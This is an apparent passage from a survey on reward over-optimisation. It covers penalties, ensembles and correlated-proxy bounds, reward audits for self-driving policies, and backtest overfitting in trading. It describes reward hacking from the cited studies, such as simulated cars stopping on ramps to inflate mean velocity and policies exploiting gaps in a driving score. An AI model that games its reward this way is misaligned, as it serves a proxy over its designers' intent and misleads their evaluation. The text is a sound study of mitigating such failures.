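A policy for a cleaning robot or a car chooses many actions in a row. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) describe such a policy by its occupancy measure, which is how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each of these frequencies by the corresponding reward and adding the results gives the policy's return. With finitely many situations and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat sides, whose corners are the occupancy measures of policies that never randomise.

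Suppose a robot divides an hour equally between cleaning the attic, cleaning the kitchen and standing idle. An hour in the attic is worth 2 points to its owner and an hour in the kitchen 3, but the proxy reward swaps these values. The fastest way to raise the proxy reward is to shift idle time to cleaning, mostly in the attic. When the idle time runs out, the robot is spending 36 minutes in the attic and 24 in the kitchen, and the true reward has risen from 1.67 to 2.4. With no idle time left, the proxy reward can rise further only if time moves from the kitchen to the attic. When the robot spends the whole hour in the attic, the proxy reward is 3 and the true reward has fallen to 2.

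To find out how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small grid worlds, random environments and tree-shaped ones, and paired true rewards with proxies at varying distances from them. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. A fall was less likely when the proxy and the true reward pointed in similar directions. The percentage depends on how they sampled the environments and rewards, so it does not estimate the risk for any real system.

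The designer can also use the geometry to decide when to stop training. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward points within an angle θ of the proxy. A step at an angle φ to the proxy is certain to raise the true reward only if θ + φ is less than 90°. For the robot, if we measure angles among changes that keep the total at one hour, θ is 38° and the move from kitchen to attic has φ = 71°. The sum is 109°, so training should stop at 36 and 24 minutes. Karwowski and colleagues base an early-stopping method on this geometry and prove that it avoids the fall in true reward. However, the designer needs to know θ, and choosing a cautious value may stop training while the true reward is still rising.

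### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

In the worked example, a strong KL penalty prevents the collapse, but it also stops the policy from writing many more good answers. No value of λ gives an average true reward above 0.64, although a policy that wrote only good answers would earn 1.

A KL penalty can fail more completely if the errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t³. If a policy gives answers with errors above 1,000 one time in a hundred, its average score rises by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead gives answers with errors above 100,000 one time in ten thousand, its score rises as much with a divergence of only 0.002 nats. The same gain requires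 less divergence as the errors become more extreme. As long as the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy is hardly better than the starting policy, because nearly all its answers are the same as before.

This strategy does not work when errors are normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 1, getting errors above 1,000 one time in a hundred would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats. If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is unbounded, its average can grow without limit as the penalty weakens, just as it can when the score threshold rises.

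The heavy-tailed theorem proves that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues searched for text that Starling 7B, an open reward model, would score as highly as possible. Their best result scored 2.24, while ordinary answers averaged 0.33. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward and add more than 13 nats of KL divergence, so a KL penalty would easily prevent it. However, their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and other reward models may have heavier tails.

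Optimising a learned reward can still fail when its error is light-tailed, if the error is not independent of true reward. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, true reward has a standard deviation of 1. Scores are exact for very good and very bad answers, but for answers within one point of average they contain normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large positive noise, so the expected true reward of the top-scoring answers falls back to zero.

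Capping the reward would remove heavy tails, but sometimes the tails are part of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give the example of stock trading, where returns are heavy-tailed and a policy with a capped reward has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

### Chi-squared penalties

KL divergence averages the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y), while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. A policy that writes only the faulty answers from the worked example has a KL divergence of 6.9 but a χ² of 999. Replacing the KL penalty with (λ/2)χ² and keeping λ at 0.5 gives 99% good answers and 1% faulty ones, which raises the average true reward from −0.70 to 0.98. The faulty answers return if the new penalty is too weak. At λ = 0.01, they make up 40% of the answers and the average true reward is 0.20.

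Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, compare a KL penalty with one that adds a chi-squared term. If rewards range from 0 to R and the penalty has weight λ, the best policy under the KL penalty can make an answer up to about exp(R/λ) times as common as before. Adding the chi-squared term lowers this limit to about 1 + R/λ. With R = 5 and λ = 0.5, the limits are roughly 22,000 and 11.

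Their algorithm applies this idea by changing one line of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Huang and colleagues prove that with n comparisons the resulting policy falls short of any chosen alternative by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is 1 + χ² for the alternative. In the worked example, C is about 2 for a policy that writes only good answers, so the old data cover that policy well. The guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that rewards are bounded, and that the set of policies the algorithm can learn includes the best penalised one. The constant of proportionality contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 when R = 5, and the best λ depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know.

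### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Skalse and colleagues count a proxy as safe only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, a condition too strict for practical use. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require only that the proxy correlate positively with the true reward on the situations and actions that the starting policy encounters. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy.

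One simulation has a few automated cars among human drivers on a highway. The true reward is minus the total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speeds correlate with shorter commutes. A policy trained on the proxy blocked the on-ramps with its cars, so highway traffic moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so no one could have predicted from data on human driving that the correlation would fail there.

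Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Let c be the correlation under the starting policy, and measure both gains over that policy in its standard deviations. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/c) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − c²) × χ²))

Here χ² compares the occupancy measures of the two policies. The bound assumes that the new policy never does anything that has zero probability under the old one.

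In the worked example, the correlation is 0.93 despite the fault. For the policy trained with the chi-squared penalty at λ = 0.5, the bound guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.35, and the measured rise is 0.48. For the policy trained with the KL penalty at the same λ, the bound is negative, so it does not guarantee any improvement.

To use the bound, a developer has to estimate c, and a rare fault can make the estimate wrong. A random sample of 500 of the old policy's answers would contain no faulty answer 61% of the time. In such a sample, the scores would match the true rewards exactly, so the estimated correlation would be 1 and the penalty in the bound would vanish. The developer would then treat every rise in score as a real improvement.

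Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on how a policy acts in each situation with penalties on the situations it ends up in. The two are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one reply per prompt, but they can differ greatly in longer tasks. In a diabetes treatment simulator, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changed the policy's actions but eventually moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

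| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The advantage is large for glucose and small for the chatbot, where the difference of 0.13 between the penalties is less than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. The figures also make every method look better than it would in practice, because each uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a developer who could not observe the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked well over a wider range of strengths.

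### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

Penalties on divergence discourage every unfamiliar answer, even one that the reward model scores correctly. Ensemble methods train several reward models and use disagreement between them to identify scores that may be unreliable.

Suppose four of five models give the faulty answer its correct score of −1, and the fifth gives it 5. The average is 0.2. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest score, −1. Uncertainty-weighted scoring subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, which gives −2.7 if the multiple is 0.5. With either method, the policy gains nothing by exploiting the fifth model's error.

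In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested both rules in an early experiment modelled on Gao and colleagues' work. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. Neither rule led to over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the final gold reward was about 30% higher than with single models when the labels were clean and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Simple averaging did not prevent over-optimisation with noisy labels.

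Reinforcement learning can move a policy further, and there the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimisation required a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

These gains depend on the models making different mistakes. The five proxies shared their training data and pretrained starting point, and differed only in data order and the random initial values of the final layer. If the annotators had preferred answers with invented sources, all five models could have learned to score such answers at 5, in which case the lowest score would be 5 and the variance zero.

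### How much a designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information it would take to remove every serious fault from the reward before training a highly capable AI system that is judged on outcomes. In the paper's model, an agent that acts at random achieves little but also does little harm, because causing a disaster takes competence. An agent that fully optimises a random reward, however, may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants.

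They prove that a proxy safe enough to optimise fully must contain at least D/a bits of information about the true reward. D measures how far the required level of safety exceeds what optimising an uninformed reward would achieve. A capable agent that tries to bring about a particular outcome has some chance of succeeding, averaged over the environments it might face, and a is that chance for the outcome where it is highest. If the required level is 0.5 and an uninformed reward would achieve 0.01, D is 2.3 bits, so if a is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. One comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, and the reward models in Gao and colleagues' main experiments learned from about 90,000 comparisons.

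The number is so large because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. Describing one good outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it, so the proxy must in effect list many alternatives.

The theorem assumes that the reward of one outcome provides no information about the reward of any other. Real reward models generalise, since someone who dislikes one power cut will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share a reward, and argue that *a* may stay just as small because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This is the weakest step in the argument, because if a few broad groups covered most of what matters and an agent could reach some outcome in a given group one time in ten, the same formula would require only 23 bits.

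Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, some proxy and some limit on optimisation together do better than acting without any information, however little information the designer can supply. The theorem does not give a way to find them. Both results apply to a reward that stays fixed. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the reward as the agent acts, but leave open when that would prevent a catastrophe.

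### Retraining on fresh comparisons

If a developer stops the worked example at λ = 1, 7.4% of the policy's answers are faulty. A thousand new comparisons would include about 140 with a faulty answer, instead of two. Optimisation has made the fault common enough for annotators to find, and a retrained reward model can learn to score faulty answers correctly before the policy is optimised further.

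Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β ln d), gives a rough prediction of the benefit. Suppose the developer splits the distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) into k equal rounds and retrains the reward model before each new one. The total gain is

k × R(d/k) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k

so retraining adds βd ln k. With the invented coefficients used earlier, α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round that reaches d = 7.4 gains nothing. Four rounds covering the same distance gain 5.1.

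This prediction assumes that every retrained model is as good around the current policy as the original was around the starting one, so that α and β never change. That requires enough new comparisons in each round. If the developer spreads a fixed number of comparisons over more rounds, each model has less new data to learn from. The prediction also assumes that the distances add up, which is roughly true only if successive rounds push the policy in the same direction. It cannot hold for very large k either, because it implies an unlimited gain from ever smaller steps, and the formula for R(d) is unreliable when steps are that small.

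Huang and colleagues regard the success of methods that collect feedback during training as evidence that missing data cause over-optimisation, but note that such feedback is expensive and often impractical to gather. Some researchers therefore try to update the reward model without new human judgements. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, R2M. Its reward model takes as input both the text and the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers the language model computes internally as it processes an answer. During each training step, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, treats the higher-scoring one as preferred, and updates a small part of the reward model on these pairs.

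Adding R2M to a reinforcement-learning algorithm raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chatbot answers, by between 5.2% and 8.0%. After a correction for answer length, the improvement was between 2.9% and 6.1%, so longer answers may explain part of the gain. On a summarisation task, the win rate rose by 6.3%. These results suggest that updating a reward model as the policy changes helps even without new labels. But the pairs contain no new information about what people want. In the worked example, an answer with an invented source would get the highest score, R2M would label it as the preferred one, and the update would reinforce the mistake. An annotator who checked the source would prefer the other answer.

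## Driving rewards that leave out part of the goal

More comparisons can correct a reward model that overrates some answers. They help less when the score leaves out something its designers care about, because a policy can then neglect that part of the goal even if every score is correct. Driving has many goals, and some are hard to put into a formula. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, describes encountering this problem while working at Waymo one day a week for six years. For example, designers of a self-driving car's objective have to define passenger comfort and decide when the car may cross a double line, which is technically illegal in California but sometimes the right thing to do.

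### A car that stops on the ramp

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied cars joining a highway from an on-ramp, using Flow, an extension of the traffic simulator SUMO. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which each driver goes as fast as possible but slows down when too close to the car in front. A neural network controls the rest. For each one, it receives the position and velocity of that car and of the cars immediately ahead and behind, and outputs an acceleration.

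The true reward favoured short commutes and little acceleration. The proxy replaced commute time with the mean velocity of all the cars, and faster traffic usually means shorter commutes. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp, like the policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation. This raised the mean velocity because the highway cars, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to make room.

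Suppose there are 20 cars, two of them on the ramp, and that all 20 travel at 24 m/s if the two merge. If the two stop instead, the other 18 can travel at 28 m/s, and the mean velocity is

(18 × 28 + 2 × 0) / 20 = 25.2 m/s

Stopping therefore earns more proxy reward than merging, and would whenever the other 18 cars could exceed 26.7 m/s. Over a one-kilometre stretch, the average commute is 42 seconds if everyone merges and 92 seconds if the two stopped cars take ten minutes. Every further minute they wait adds six seconds to the average commute, without limit, but leaves the mean velocity at 25.2 m/s, because a stopped car can lower the mean only by its own share.

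### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies in four simulated tasks. They trained networks of different sizes on each proxy and then measured the true reward. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell | Abrupt fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
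| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Mean velocity instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic restrictions | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Pandemic restrictions | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (an Atari game) | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | An added penalty for shooting | No | No |
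| Blood glucose | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward. With four of them, networks above a certain size switched to a different kind of behaviour, and the true reward dropped sharply. A developer extrapolating from smaller networks would have had no warning, so Pan and colleagues also built detectors for aberrant policies.

Four of the proxies contained the right goals with the wrong weights, and only one of these did harm. Of the other five, which measured something other than the goal or measured the goal in only one place, four did harm. Nine cases that the researchers chose themselves are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the merge example, where even a small weight on commute time would have lowered the policy's reward for every minute a car waited.

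The count of five harmful proxies also depends on what the experiment varies. In Riverraid, when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although Pan and colleagues list this proxy as harmless. In the traffic task, giving the network finer control of acceleration left the proxy reward roughly constant but reduced the true reward.

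The glucose result depends on whose goal counts as the true one. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues took the viewpoint of a patient who needs the cheapest plan, but a patient with good insurance might consider the same policy an improvement.

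### Why a positive correlation did not prevent the harm

Pan and colleagues tested whether the harmful proxies were correlated with the true rewards. They took two versions of a policy, one from the first 1% of training and one from the point where its proxy reward was highest, ran each 30 times, and correlated the proxy and true rewards across the runs. In most cases the correlation was clearly positive, even where the true reward fell as networks grew. It was lower for the later version, but still high. The exception was mean velocity in the merge task, where the correlation was negative, so a designer who could measure commute times would have had a warning.

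This kind of correlation is measured across runs of a single policy, but optimisation switches to a different policy. Suppose a policy that merges has a mean velocity of 23 m/s on a busy day and 25 m/s on a quiet one, with average commutes of 43 and 40 seconds. A second policy, which stops two of the 20 cars for ten minutes, has mean velocities of 24.3 and 26.1 m/s on the same days, with average commutes of 93 and 91 seconds. Under either policy, the faster day has the shorter commute, so the correlation is as strong as it could be. But switching from the first policy to the second raises the mean velocity and more than doubles the average commute.

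Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount in situations that the reference policy (used to measure the correlation) never visits, such as the blocked ramps in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation.

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose is to train the policy against the worst reward that has the measured correlation r with the proxy. With gains over the reference policy in standard deviations, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, they prove that

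gain in true reward ≥ r × (gain in proxy reward) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in proxy reward)²)

In the earlier example of the chatbot that invents sources, this bound guarantees that the policy trained with the chi-squared penalty gains 0.48, which is also its measured gain. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guaranteed only 0.35. Neither bound covers a policy that does something the reference policy never does, which could include stopping a car on the ramp permanently.

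### From hand-written rewards to learned ones

Pan and colleagues wrote all nine proxies by hand and made them faulty on purpose. None was a reward model trained on human judgements, so the experiments do not show how often learned rewards fail in this way.

Learned rewards can also leave out part of the goal, and Dragan describes two ways this can happen. A harmful feature may be absent from the training data, so the reward model never learns to penalise it. Or a feature may be good in the small amounts that annotators see but bad in large amounts. If people compared recordings of ordinary highway traffic, a reward model could learn that faster traffic is better without training on any recordings of a car abandoned on a ramp.

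An engineer can read a hand-written reward formula and notice that commute time is missing. A learned reward model has no readable formula, but a developer who finds the problem can add comparisons that include a stranded car.

It is less clear whether the effect of network size carries over. Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter language model was no better at exploiting a reward model than one with 1.2 billion. Those sizes differ only by a factor of five, and Pan and colleagues tested a much wider range, so the results do not contradict each other.

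### The crash rate that a reward accepts

Pan and colleagues deliberately put faults in their reward functions, while Knox and colleagues looked for accidental ones in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, examining ten of the papers closely. They devised eight checks, most of which a designer can apply to a reward function before training.

One check is whether the reward measures outcomes or only a style of driving that usually leads to them. Thirteen of the 19 publications rewarded style, for instance by penalising lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Other checks cover missing goals, outcomes counted twice, and loopholes, such as driving in circles to collect points for progress. Two more concern how researchers design the reward and specify the task. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the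 reward by trial and error until the policy looked satisfactory, and only one of the ten closely examined papers specified its task thoroughly.

Even a natural measure of progress can fail such scrutiny. Suppose the reward is proportional to how much of the route the car completes. A taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway then scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though Knox and colleagues would rather use the second.

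The two remaining checks concern crashes. The simpler one compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Knox and colleagues could do the calculation for nine rewards, and seven of them scored the crash higher. Under one of the seven, a car that crashed halfway along a one-kilometre route scored 501 points, nearly all for distance covered, and the parked car scored 0.

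The other check is to calculate how often a car can crash before it would score better by staying parked. Knox and colleagues applied it to a 2018 reward for crossing an intersection. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and it earns 1 point for reaching the other side.

- A successful crossing takes 4 seconds and scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- A crash halfway across scores −10 − 0.1 = −10.1.
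- A car that stays still until the 20-second time limit scores −1.

If a share p of the crossings succeed and the rest end in a crash, driving and staying still have the same expected score when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. Driving therefore scores better than staying still unless about one crossing in six ends in a crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so this is one crash every 110 metres. The most cautious of the nine rewards accepts about one crash per kilometre, which is 2,000 times the estimated crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

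To limit the acceptable crash rate to one per 100,000 kilometres, the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 9 million points instead of 10. With a penalty that large, a policy that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or raising the penalty gradually to its proper value during training.

A reward that makes a high crash rate acceptable does not necessarily lead to many crashes. Under the intersection reward, a policy that crosses safely scores higher than one that crashes. The acceptable crash rate matters when driving more safely takes longer, because it determines how much risk the policy should take to arrive sooner.

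### Composite scores

By 2026, researchers often train driving policies on scores that combine several goals. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReward*, give the formula for a common one, the PDM score:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

The score rewards causing no collision (NC), staying on the drivable area (DAC), making progress (EP), keeping a safe time to collision (TTC), and comfort (C). Each term is at most 1. NC and DAC multiply everything else, so a car that causes a crash scores 0 however far it has travelled.

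The formula passes Knox and colleagues' simpler crash test. A car that stays parked when it should be moving can score 7/12, or 0.58, with 0 for progress and 1 for everything else. The formula does less well on the other test. A perfect drive scores 1 and a crash scores 0, so if every drive ends in one or the other, driving has a higher expected score than staying parked when more than 58% of drives are perfect. That threshold is about 1.4 successes per crash, compared with five for the intersection reward. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the PDM score covers a short scene rather than a whole trip.

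*HAD* (2026) shows what the extra terms contribute. A driving policy trained only on a distance measure scored 62.6 out of 100 on an extended version of the PDM score, while one trained on the PDM score itself scored 87.8. The first policy did much worse on one of the two comfort measures (3.9 against 84.5) and somewhat worse on collisions (92.0 against 97.9). A third policy, trained with each goal treated separately instead of added into one number, scored slightly higher overall, at 88.6. The test favoured the second and third policies because they were trained on much the same measures it used. Goals missing from both the reward and the test would not affect any of these figures.

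### Waymo's rater-feedback score

Waymo's rater-feedback score is based on human ratings of up to three possible paths for the car in each recorded scene of a Waymo dataset. A policy proposes its own path, and its score depends on how close that path comes to a rated one and how high the rating was.

*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways for a policy to exploit this score. The score checks the car's position only at 3 and 5 seconds, so a path could swerve into the next lane after 1.5 seconds and return by 3 seconds without losing a point. The score also uses only the rated path that gives the best result, so a policy can specialise in whichever highly rated path is easiest to imitate.

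Lu and colleagues changed both features in the training reward but kept the original score for evaluation. The amended reward checks the position at every second from 1 to 5 and averages over all the rated paths, giving more weight to those with higher ratings. These weights depend only on the ratings, so the policy cannot change them by steering towards one path.

The averaging could create a new fault by giving a higher reward for driving into an obstacle than for avoiding it. Suppose two paths are both rated 8, and one passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right. Under the original score, following either path exactly earns 8. The amended reward gives each path half the weight, so following one exactly and getting no credit for the other earns 4. If a path down the middle, into the obstacle, got 70% of the credit for each, it would earn 5.6. Whether this can happen depends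 on how quickly the credit falls with distance from a rated path.

Lu and colleagues trained on 338 scenes and tested on 100 others. With the original score as the reward, the best test result during training was 7.99. Checking more positions gave 7.97, weighted averaging gave 8.15, and the best combination of the two gave 8.21. An unweighted average gave only 7.83, even with the extra checks. The test could hardly have detected a benefit from the extra checks alone, because it used the original score, which ignores everything between the two checkpoints. A policy that stopped swerving at 1.5 seconds would have scored no higher. Measuring the swerves directly would have been more informative.

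In another version of the training, every proposed path for a scene followed the same predicted manoeuvre. The score on the training scenes kept rising, reaching 8.16, while the test score fell. Lu and colleagues call this the standard signature of reward hacking. By Lambert's distinction it looks more like overfitting, because the same measure improved on the training scenes and got worse on new ones.

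### DriveReward, a learned driving reward

Computing the PDM score requires exact data on the positions of other vehicles and the edges of the road, which most driving footage lacks. Chen and colleagues trained DriveReward-1B, a vision-language model with about a billion parameters, to predict the score instead. Its input is the view from the front camera, the car's speed and acceleration, a navigation instruction such as "turn left", and a proposed path. It writes an explanation and then its scores.

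The training data come from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark based on recorded trips. Chen and colleagues report 200,000 examples in one place and 300,000 in another. Recorded driving contains few mistakes, so they added paths from other situations and from planning software, many of them bad. A simulator computed the five parts of the PDM score for each path. They then added two goals that the PDM score leaves out, following the navigation instruction and driving legally. They checked the first by comparing the end of the path with where the human driver went, and used a larger vision-language model to look for red-light violations and solid-line crossings. DriveReward therefore learned from rules and another model's judgements rather than from human preferences.

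On a test set of 5,000 examples, its predictions were right 80.6% of the time for collisions and 81.2% for the drivable area. Reinforcement learning on the predicted scores still raised the true PDM scores of three driving policies, from 80.8 to 82.2, from 85.6 to 86.8 and from 89.1 to 90.7. Training the first two on the exact rules gave 83.3 and 87.9, so the learned reward achieved about half the gain of the exact rules.

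DriveReward was much less useful for choosing between finished paths. When another policy proposed four paths per scene, always choosing the best one would have raised the average score from 90.3 to 93.0, but DriveReward's choices raised it only to 90.5.

Chen and colleagues also added the predicted scores for instructions and legality to the exact PDM score. This improved or maintained the safety measures of all three policies they tested, but progress fell by 0.2 to 0.8 points. Progress may have fallen partly because the two new terms reduce its weight from 5/12 to 5/16.

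They then applied DriveReward to Bench2Drive, a benchmark in a different simulator that was not used in its training. Bench2Drive is closed-loop, whereas the NAVSIM tests were open-loop.

| Reward used in training | Driving score | Success rate (%) | Efficiency | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 40.2 | 14.5 | 122.1 | 42.9 |
| PDM score predicted by DriveReward | 51.4 | 20.8 | 124.0 | 19.2 |
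| Exact PDM score | 55.0 | 25.0 | 124.4 | 14.8 |
| Exact PDM score plus predicted instructions and legality | 57.1 | 27.2 | 128.3 | 11.4 |

The learned reward raised the driving score by about three quarters as much as the exact rules did, which is good evidence that it can transfer to a new simulator. However, comfort fell by more than half, and it fell most under the rewards that produced the best driving scores.

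Comfort fell further when the policy trained on the exact rules than when it trained on DriveReward, so DriveReward's limited training data on comfort cannot be the main cause of the drop. Nearly all of its training examples had a perfect comfort score. Comfort makes up only a sixth of the weighted part of the PDM score, so a policy can raise its score by giving up some comfort for progress or safety. The PDM score may also define comfort more leniently than Bench2Drive does. On NAVSIM, the same kind of training left comfort at or near 100.

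## Trading strategies chosen on past prices

Unlike a driving score, which can leave out comfort or legality, a Sharpe ratio calculated after costs may include everything a fund cares about. But the fund can only calculate it on past prices, and it will make or lose money on future ones. The backtest is the proxy reward, and choosing the trading rule with the best backtest works like best-of-n sampling, with rules in place of answers. If the chosen rule then performs worse than its backtest, this is usually overfitting by Lambert's distinction.

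### The best of N worthless strategies

Suppose that none of the N strategies has any skill, so every true Sharpe ratio is zero. The backtested ratios still differ by luck, and the fund picks the luckiest. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the winner's average score. If s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, then

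expected best ≈ s × [0.423 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))]

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, and e is about 2.718. The highest of many normal draws approximately follows the Gumbel distribution, which has a long right tail. It peaks at the first of the two Φ⁻¹ values, its width is the difference between them, and its mean lies 0.577 widths above the peak.

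For 100 strategies, the two values are 2.33 and 2.68, and the bracket is 2.53. With a spread of s = 0.5, the best worthless strategy has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.27. For 1,000 strategies it is 1.63. A spread of 0.5 is realistic for four years of data, because luck alone gives worthless strategies a spread of about 1/√y over y years. The last column of the table shows how long a backtest must be for the best one's expected Sharpe ratio to fall to 1.

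| Strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio (s = 0.5) | Years of data needed to bring it down to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1.27 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 14.9 |

If 45 independent trials of worthless strategies are run on five years of data, the best one can be expected to show a Sharpe ratio of 1. A thousand versions of one moving-average rule make nearly the same trades and may amount to only a few dozen independent trials, so the formula overstates the role of luck in such a search if each version is counted separately.

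Holding back some of the data helps only if the fund stops searching before it looks at the held-out part. If the fund tests 20 worthless strategies on a single held-out year, the best of them has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 for that year. Bailey and colleagues object to the hold-out method because it doesn't account for the number of trials. They also point out that a researcher who claims to have held back data usually had access to all of it.

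### The Deflated Sharpe Ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this reasoning into a test. The researcher first counts the trials and measures the spread of their Sharpe ratios. The formula above then gives a threshold S₀, the score that the best of that many worthless strategies would reach on average. The last step measures how far the chosen strategy's ratio S lies above the threshold, in standard errors, and converts the result to a probability:

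DSR = Φ( (S − S₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × S + ¼ (kurtosis − 1) × S²) )

T is the number of returns, and S and S₀ are ratios per period (per day, for daily returns) rather than per year. Skewness is negative for a strategy that makes many small gains and a few large losses, and kurtosis is high when extreme returns are common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both increase the denominator, which lowers the result for a strategy that beats the threshold.

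If a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over four years of normally distributed daily returns was the only one the researcher tried, the threshold is zero and the DSR is 0.999. If it was the best of 100 strategies whose Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold is 1.27 and the DSR falls to 0.68. If it was the best of 1,000 with the same standard deviation, the DSR is 0.40. Researchers usually require a DSR of 0.95, which after 100 trials would take a Sharpe ratio of about 2.1.

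A DSR of 0.68 means that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of exactly 1.27 would score below 1.5 in 68% of such backtests. It is not the probability that the strategy is good. The result also depends on counting every trial. A researcher who counts only 10 of 100 trials would use a threshold of 0.79 instead of 1.27 and report a DSR of 0.92.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

A second test, from Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, measures whether winning on one part of the data predicts anything about another part. It requires the returns of every strategy in the search, including the failures. Bailey and colleagues call the procedure combinatorially symmetric cross-validation. With the common choice of 16 blocks, it works as follows:

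1. Cut the search period into 16 blocks of equal length.
2. Assign eight blocks to one half and eight to the other. There are 12,870 ways to do this, and the test uses all of them.
3. For each split, find the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio in the first half, and look up its rank among all the strategies in the second half.
4. Count the splits in which that winner ranks no better than the median in the second half. Their share of the total is the probability of backtest overfitting, or PBO.

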